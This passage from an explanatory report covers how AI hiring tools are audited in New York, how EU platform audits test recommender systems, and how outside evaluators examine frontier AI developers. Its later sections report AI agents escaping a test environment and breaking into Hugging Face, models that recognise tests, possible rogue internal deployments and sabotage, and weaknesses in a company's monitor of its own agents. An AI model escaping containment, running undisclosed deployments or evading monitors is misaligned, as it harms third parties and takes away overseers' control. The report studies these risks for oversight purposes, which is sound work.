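The ratio does not account for who was qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 40 of each, so both ratios are 1. If 40 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified, and the tool selected only qualified people, it selected every qualified man but rejected a third of the qualified women.

The city's choice was practical because an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing who would have done the job well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) acknowledge this in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work at Eticas, which audited Barcelona's employment agency and sells software for New York audits. They also object that a model can use language or another trait as a stand-in for race, and that its output does not show who eventually got a job.

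It can also be hard to say what counts as "the tool". One company's software may read the CVs and another's may rank them, while the employer sets the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) note in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer, and that the software companies can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The hotel chain could therefore be required to get an audit that depends on its supplier's cooperation.

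#### Small groups

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compared this threshold with census figures for New York. If an applicant pool resembled the city, an auditor could leave out American Indian and Alaska Native people, who make up about 0.2% of the population. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but the men and women among them each make up less than 2%, so an auditor could leave them out of the results for race and sex combined.

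They want the city to abolish the 2% rule. Abolishing it would make these groups visible, but their ratios would often be meaningless. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, a group at the 2% threshold has 20 members. If the tool selects half of all applicants and treats this group like everyone else, the group's ratio will still fall below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time. Combining several years of applications would probably make the ratios more informative for these groups.

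#### Whose applicants?

New York City's law gives little detail on which applicants audits should count. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York, based on the audits' population figures. The city's rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at any one of them.

The hotel chain shortlisted 460 of 6,000 men and 340 of 6,000 women, so the women's rate was 74% of the men's. If the auditor pooled these figures with those of nine other employers with the same numbers of applicants, each of which shortlisted 460 men and 460 women, the ratio would rise to 97% (4,480 ÷ 4,600). The chain could then publish that figure as the result for its tool.

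Combining results for different kinds of jobs can have the same effect. At Barcelona's employment agency, the hiring totals looked fair, but women did worse in full-time and mid-salary jobs. A Stanford study reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) found that hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

### How many employers have published an audit?

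In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits in the way a determined job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The law also requires employers to tell applicants that they use an automated tool, so the students looked for those notices too. Wright and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Null Compliance*:

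| Employers searched | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than jobs such as hotel cleaning.

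The students found the search slow and frustrating. On average they clicked through 17 to 19 pages, often without finding anything. Some audits were in website footers, and others were among privacy notices or diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

#### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The search could not establish that 95% of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. Two would be lawful: the employer may use no such tool, or may have correctly decided that its tool falls outside the law. Three would probably be breaches: using a tool without knowing about the law, using one while still looking for an auditor, or keeping an unfavourable audit private. The employer may also have published the audit somewhere hard to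 find, or sent the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they cannot tell which employers the law covers. For example, if two hotel chains used the same ranking tool, only the one whose recruiters follow the scores closely would need an audit, and applicants could not tell which one that was.

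When the researchers wrote to employers to check their results, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits the students had missed, which suggests that the students overlooked others as well. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

A longer search found more audits but the same pattern. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law, and found audits from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap is large, but it is not a rate of non-compliance, since much of that software may fall outside the law.

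#### Reasons to keep an audit private

Employers have a motive not to publish audit results. At $1,500 a day, a year without an audit would cost at most $547,500 in fines if the city counted one violation a day. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, by vacancy or by applicant. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking Local Law 144 is safer than complying.

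There is some evidence that employers withhold audits. In a companion study, several auditing firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, but only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues could read were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

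The published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers have the most reason to withhold unfavourable audits. However, this evidence does not prove that employers publish selectively. The auditors spoke from memory, and the employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. One report can cover several tools or jobs, so the 44 reports contained 116 audits. Eleven firms conducted these audits, which covered tools from 22 suppliers.

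In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine low ratios out of 386, but they counted individual ratios, not audits. Their reports contained about 30 ratios each on average, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. Some audits will have a low ratio by chance. If a tool treats all groups fairly and an audit includes five groups of 20 people, there is about an even chance that at least one group's ratio will fall below 0.8.

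All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Some auditors also seem to have miscalculated. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors apparently differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. If they disagree about a calculation that the city's rules define, they are likely to disagree much more about vaguer criteria.

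#### Invented applicants

The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applications for a statistically significant result. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and 9% were unclear about which they used.

In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores don't test the tool, because they will favour no group even if the tool itself would. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Test data can still be useful if the auditor runs realistic applications through the actual tool, as the ranking tool's provider did with 3,000 old applications, but readers need to know how the auditor obtained both the applications and the scores.

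#### Missing applicants

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, auditors left out far more applicants for this reason than they included in the calculation. The city requires auditors to state how many people they left out, but not to work out how including them might change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did that themselves. Suppose the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants gave no details. Any number of these *x* applicants might belong to the group, so its true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

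For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and their ratio 0.6. If it selected all 50, the women's rate would be 95/150, or 63%, and their ratio about 1.27. Women could therefore be at a large disadvantage or a large advantage even though the published ratio is 0.9.

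By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would fall to 28%. Even that is pessimistic, because it assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, and few tools would reject everyone who skipped a question about race. The calculation shows that readers cannot rely on a ratio of 0.9 when many applicants are missing, but not that 28% of the tools discriminate.

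#### The second year

Periodic audits should let readers see whether a tool is improving. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed an audit. Several others had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who had not saved the first could not compare them.

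Even when both years' reports were available, they were difficult to compare. Some 2024 reports appeared to use applications from the same period as the previous year's, so they contained no information about what had happened since. Others mixed old and new applications. Without a version number, readers could not tell whether a change in the ratio came from a new model, new applicants or a different choice of data. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

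JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies also posted reports on tools from the supplier HireVue that shared many identical figures, probably because the auditor had pooled the data. A reader comparing the four companies might mistake this for agreement between independent audits.

Some auditors and suppliers nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One audit that used only test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

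### What happened when the state checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, the helpline told the tester to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore no evidence that employers were complying, especially as applicants seldom know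 that a tool has scored them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

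The 17 are potential violations rather than companies, so the figure does not mean that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. Nobody has confirmed that each one was a breach. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published an audit. The comparison therefore left out employers that had published nothing, which may well include the worst offenders.

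#### What the city has changed

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, staff training, technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding offenders without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work at DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But their account of the city's response is consistent with DLA Piper's and more detailed.

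The department's refusal to look for offenders matters most, because employers that never publish an audit are the hardest to catch through complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. The department cited limited resources, not a lack of legal power, to defend its approach, which supports the Comptroller's reading.

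According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has since increased the department's budget and staff, and the department has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, advises clients to list their automated hiring tools now.

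The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in the City Council in spring 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would mainly help applicants who already suspect a problem, since others may never learn that a tool ranked them 150th. To reach employers that stay silent, the city could require each large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. Gerchick and colleagues similarly propose that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public website.

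### What the EU's auditors have to decide

It is clear whom the law covers in the EU, unlike in New York, because the European Commission designates each very large platform and search engine by name. A missing audit is therefore easy to notice. Deciding what an audit should test is much harder, because the auditor must reach a separate conclusion on each of a platform's duties under the Digital Services Act, and most of these duties have no measure equivalent to New York's impact ratio.

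Some duties are fairly specific. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main factors that determine what its recommender system shows. If it offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them, and the largest platforms must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. An auditor can read the explanation and try the settings, but must also judge whether the explanation is accurate and the settings work as described.

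The duty to assess risk is broader. A platform must identify and assess the dangers its service poses to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and then reduce them. The auditor has to judge whether the platform's measures are effective, rest on evidence and operate in practice. Suppose a platform concludes that its recommendations pose only a low risk of showing teenagers videos that encourage eating disorders. An auditor can easily check that the platform did an assessment and considered teenagers. To judge whether "low" is right, the auditor would need to know how often teenagers see such videos and how often is too often, and the Act does not set a figure for the second.

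The Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but leave the auditor to decide what meets that standard. Auditors and platforms have also had to interpret for themselves what the Act means by "plain and intelligible language" and by the "most significant" criteria in a recommender system.

### How auditors tested AI-powered systems

Auditors completed a first round of audits in 2024 and a second in 2025, and a third is due in late 2026. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how they had tested AI in the first round. They read the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited the first three platforms and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared what the auditors said they had done to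 check three duties:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to known minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
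| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from a list of permitted options | Relied on contracts that make the party controlling the data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

EY's checks differed substantially between platforms. It tested what YouTube's recommendation options did, but for Facebook and Instagram it reported only that users could find and use the options. An option that had no effect could therefore pass the Facebook and Instagram check, although it would fail the YouTube test.

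The three approaches to sensitive data (a permitted list, a contract and a keyword filter) can also all work as designed without preventing indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" may still be able to reach them by selecting people who follow glucose-monitor brands. To detect this, the auditor would have to look at who received the advertisements.

Platforms' explanations are not always reliable evidence either. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research that tested TikTok with accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos these accounts saw, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that each video had a clear explanation would have missed the false ones.

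#### The auditor who admits a limit

KPMG reached its negative conclusion on TikTok's recommendation options because it could not assess every change TikTok made to its recommender systems during the audit period. EY reached a positive conclusion on YouTube's options, although its test appears to show only that they worked when the auditors tried them. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who acknowledged what they could not test gave less favorable conclusions than those who made claims without supporting figures.

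If this pattern is real, a candid auditor makes its client look bad, and someone who ranked the platforms by their audit results would learn more about the auditors than about the platforms. But the evidence is only one KPMG report and three EY reports, so the pattern may just reflect a difference between the two firms. KPMG may also have applied the rules more strictly, since the auditor's conclusion is supposed to cover the whole period.

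The study is also limited because the researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, and the missing accuracy figure for YouTube may be in a confidential annex. They treat the nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram as a sign that EY did not examine either platform closely enough, but Meta owns both and may run them on much of the same technology. Their criticism is most convincing for tests that could not have revealed a breach even if the auditor had carried them out perfectly.

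#### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create accounts that behave like real users and to record what the platform shows those accounts. To test an option meant to turn off profiling, an auditor could use one group of accounts to watch football videos and another to watch cooking videos, then select the option on all of them. If the two groups still received different recommendations, the platform might still be using their viewing histories.

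The auditor would need a baseline, because two identical accounts rarely see exactly the same videos. Suppose pairs of football accounts share 60% of their recommendations. If a football account and a cookery account also share about 60%, the option seems to work, but if they share only 20%, it probably does not.

An auditor could use the same method to check advertising to minors by opening accounts with a stated age of 15, giving them different interests, and seeing whether their advertisements differed accordingly. This would miss children who claim to be adults, unless the auditor also simulated children who lie about their age.

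The length of each session, the country and the way the accounts behave can change the results of such tests, and a platform might detect the accounts and treat them differently. An auditor would also have to repeat the tests during the year, since platforms change often. Solarova and colleagues specialise in this kind of research, so it is unsurprising that they prefer it, but the tests do examine what users actually receive, which reading a policy or a contract does not.

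### When the Commission is already investigating

KPMG issued a disclaimer of opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission had opened proceedings on the matter. KPMG's caution is understandable, since the Commission has stronger powers to obtain evidence and will decide the legal question itself. An auditor that approved the platform's conduct might soon have to explain why the Commission had fined it. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a serious problem, so if auditors always decline to give an opinion in such cases, their reports will contain no findings on the duties that readers most want to know about. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok's audit did not examine how well the platform can tell children from adults.

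An auditor that withholds a verdict could still report its tests and their results. This would give readers some evidence during Commission investigations, which can take longer than the year between audits.

### When a platform changes its auditor

The social network X replaced an auditor that had been relatively critical of it. A company can have ordinary reasons for changing auditors, such as price or a conflict of interest, so the change alone does not show that X wanted an easier audit. But platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so a firm that writes a critical report risks losing the client. The Act's ten-year limit does not stop a platform from replacing the firm sooner.

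A change of auditor also makes successive reports harder to compare. If one firm finds that a platform breaches its duty on recommendations and a new firm finds the next year that it complies, the platform may have fixed the problem, or the new firm may have used a weaker test. The differences between EY's and KPMG's methods show that a weaker test is a realistic explanation. Readers could tell which had happened if the new auditor repeated its predecessor's test on every duty with a negative conclusion and explained any change in method.

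### One narrow number or many broad duties

New York's audits are easy to read and check. Anyone with the number of applicants and selections in each group can recalculate the ratios, which is how Gerchick and colleagues found mistakes in audits they had not carried out. By contrast, nobody outside EY can recalculate "reasonable accuracy". Even a perfect New York audit, though, would not cover age discrimination, whether a recruiter read the applications, or who got the job. The EU's auditors have to consider a much wider range of harms, including some that nobody has yet found a good way to measure.

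The two schemes also have different weaknesses. An employer in New York can avoid the audit by deciding that the law does not apply to it, with little risk that anyone will check. A very large platform in the EU can't do that, but it can influence how it is audited, because the auditor may base its criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. After an unfavourable result, the platform must respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations, and the Commission can use the report as a reason to investigate, whereas an employer in New York only has to publish the result.

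Audits in both places depend heavily on what the audited company supplies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators redo a small random sample of completed audits in full, running the system itself to confirm that the data are genuine. The Comptroller's review came close to this for 32 companies and found many more potential problems than the city had, even though it started from published audits. In the EU, a regulator could do the same for a few duties each year, using simulated accounts that the platform does not know about.

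The EU could also adopt a fixed calculation like New York's for those few duties. It might, for example, require every auditor to report how much recommendations differ between accounts with profiling switched off. Results would then be comparable across platforms and auditors. But platforms would have a reason to optimise for that one measure, as employers do with the four-fifths rule, so auditors would still need the freedom to run their own tests.

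## How are developers of the most capable models audited?

The hotel chain's auditor could not examine the language model behind the ranking tool because it belongs to another company. A few outside evaluators now study such companies using internal information, under agreements with the developers. The developer usually limits what the evaluators may see and can remove confidential details from their reports. The law requires little auditing so far, since Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028 and the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary.

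These evaluators also ask different questions from the chain's auditor, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack or work against its own developer. Even a thorough assessment of that kind would not show the chain whether the model marks down women's CVs.

### What an audit of a whole company would cover

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described what a full audit of a frontier developer might look like. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would assess the company as a whole, including its systems, computing hardware and governance, because examining one part in isolation could mislead them.

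A developer's systems include the products on sale, unfinished models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product.

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, so a secret training run is hard to hide from an auditor who can compare the chip-hours a company has available with the chip-hours it has recorded. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its records of training, research and customer use add up to 190 million, the auditor should ask about the other 26 million. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but it would also be enough to run 24,000 chips for 45 days on an undisclosed model.

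Governance covers who can stop a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. Reviewing it also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a safety report deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the launch date.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The researchers describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

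| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities, brief red-teaming, a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
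| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
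| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including data centres at short notice | Tamper-evident hardware records, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company's own claims. If a developer claims that its model cannot reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, an AAL-1 auditor runs their own tests for three weeks and reports finding no such ability, but has to trust the company about which model it will release. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats the company's tests, which can expose a company that reported only its best results, and confirms that managers followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor can say that no large training run went undisclosed. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company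 is trying to cheat and is well funded. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, though it said heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027. Its many co-authors include staff of three evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would probably do some of the auditing, so they know the practical obstacles well but also stand to gain from demand for it.

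### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began by checking Anthropic's own argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation.

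METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its accompanying summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which weakens evidence from behaviour alone. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

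METR added that it was more confident because customers had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a different Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

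The company's evidence did not support its claim, and that finding was more useful than the agreement or disagreement with the claim itself. Similarly, in a financial audit, a company's accounts can show roughly the right profit even though half the receipts are missing. The missing receipts still matter because next year's profit figure may be wrong.

Anthropic largely set the scope of these reviews, since METR was checking claims that Anthropic had chosen to make. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, states that Anthropic also had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the facts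 behind it.

### An assessment of four companies at once

METR tried a broader method for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval.

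METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive serious attempts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

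This exercise is the closest in the group to a periodic audit, because METR designed it to be repeated at intervals whether or not a company releases a model. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

The terms still favoured the companies. Any of them could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four participants saw its draft and left. Employers in New York can similarly keep unfavourable audits private. METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It acknowledged, as few auditors do, that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement.

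### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

METR later published a short independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Goyal and colleagues noted that METR could not query the main model, so it could not test an explanation by putting that model in a similar situation again.

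An investigation like this one explains a failure after the event and may not cover everything an auditor would want to know. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's staff also decided how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when they saw the agents coordinating, and how soon to resume. These are governance decisions, and an accurate account of what the agents did cannot settle whether the people in charge acted sensibly.

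The incident strengthened the case for examining models earlier. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, but the timing of the incident supports it.

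METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR has not verified the fixes, so the findings still lack the follow-up that would normally close them.

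### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, which has a precedent in banking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

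Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under the new terms, though it can still require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the increase comes from using AI to do the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

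METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the result similarly. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR thought the true speedup could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave 1.9, and that other ways of doing the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

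Because that range is so wide, the other evidence matters a great deal, but readers cannot see most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the redacted evidence only in general terms, so readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. AAL-2 includes records of this kind. The assessment therefore matched an AAL-2 audit in length and interviews, but it lacked one of AAL-2's main safeguards and covered much less of the company.

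#### What inside access revealed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, comes closer to an audit finding because it compares Anthropic with a limit the company had set for itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

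In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

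The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own staff had. Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the difference. This case is probably the best evidence so far that inside access is worth having.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the work. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and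 a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The dropped check on computing power supports Gyges's argument about authority, because METR could report the change but could not prevent it. The May and November reviews seem to weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Anthropic did not pay METR for the autumn assessment, but it did let METR use its models for free. METR depends most on access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

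### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors and described how they would work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms, and Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own terms.

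| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and unfinished versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
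| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

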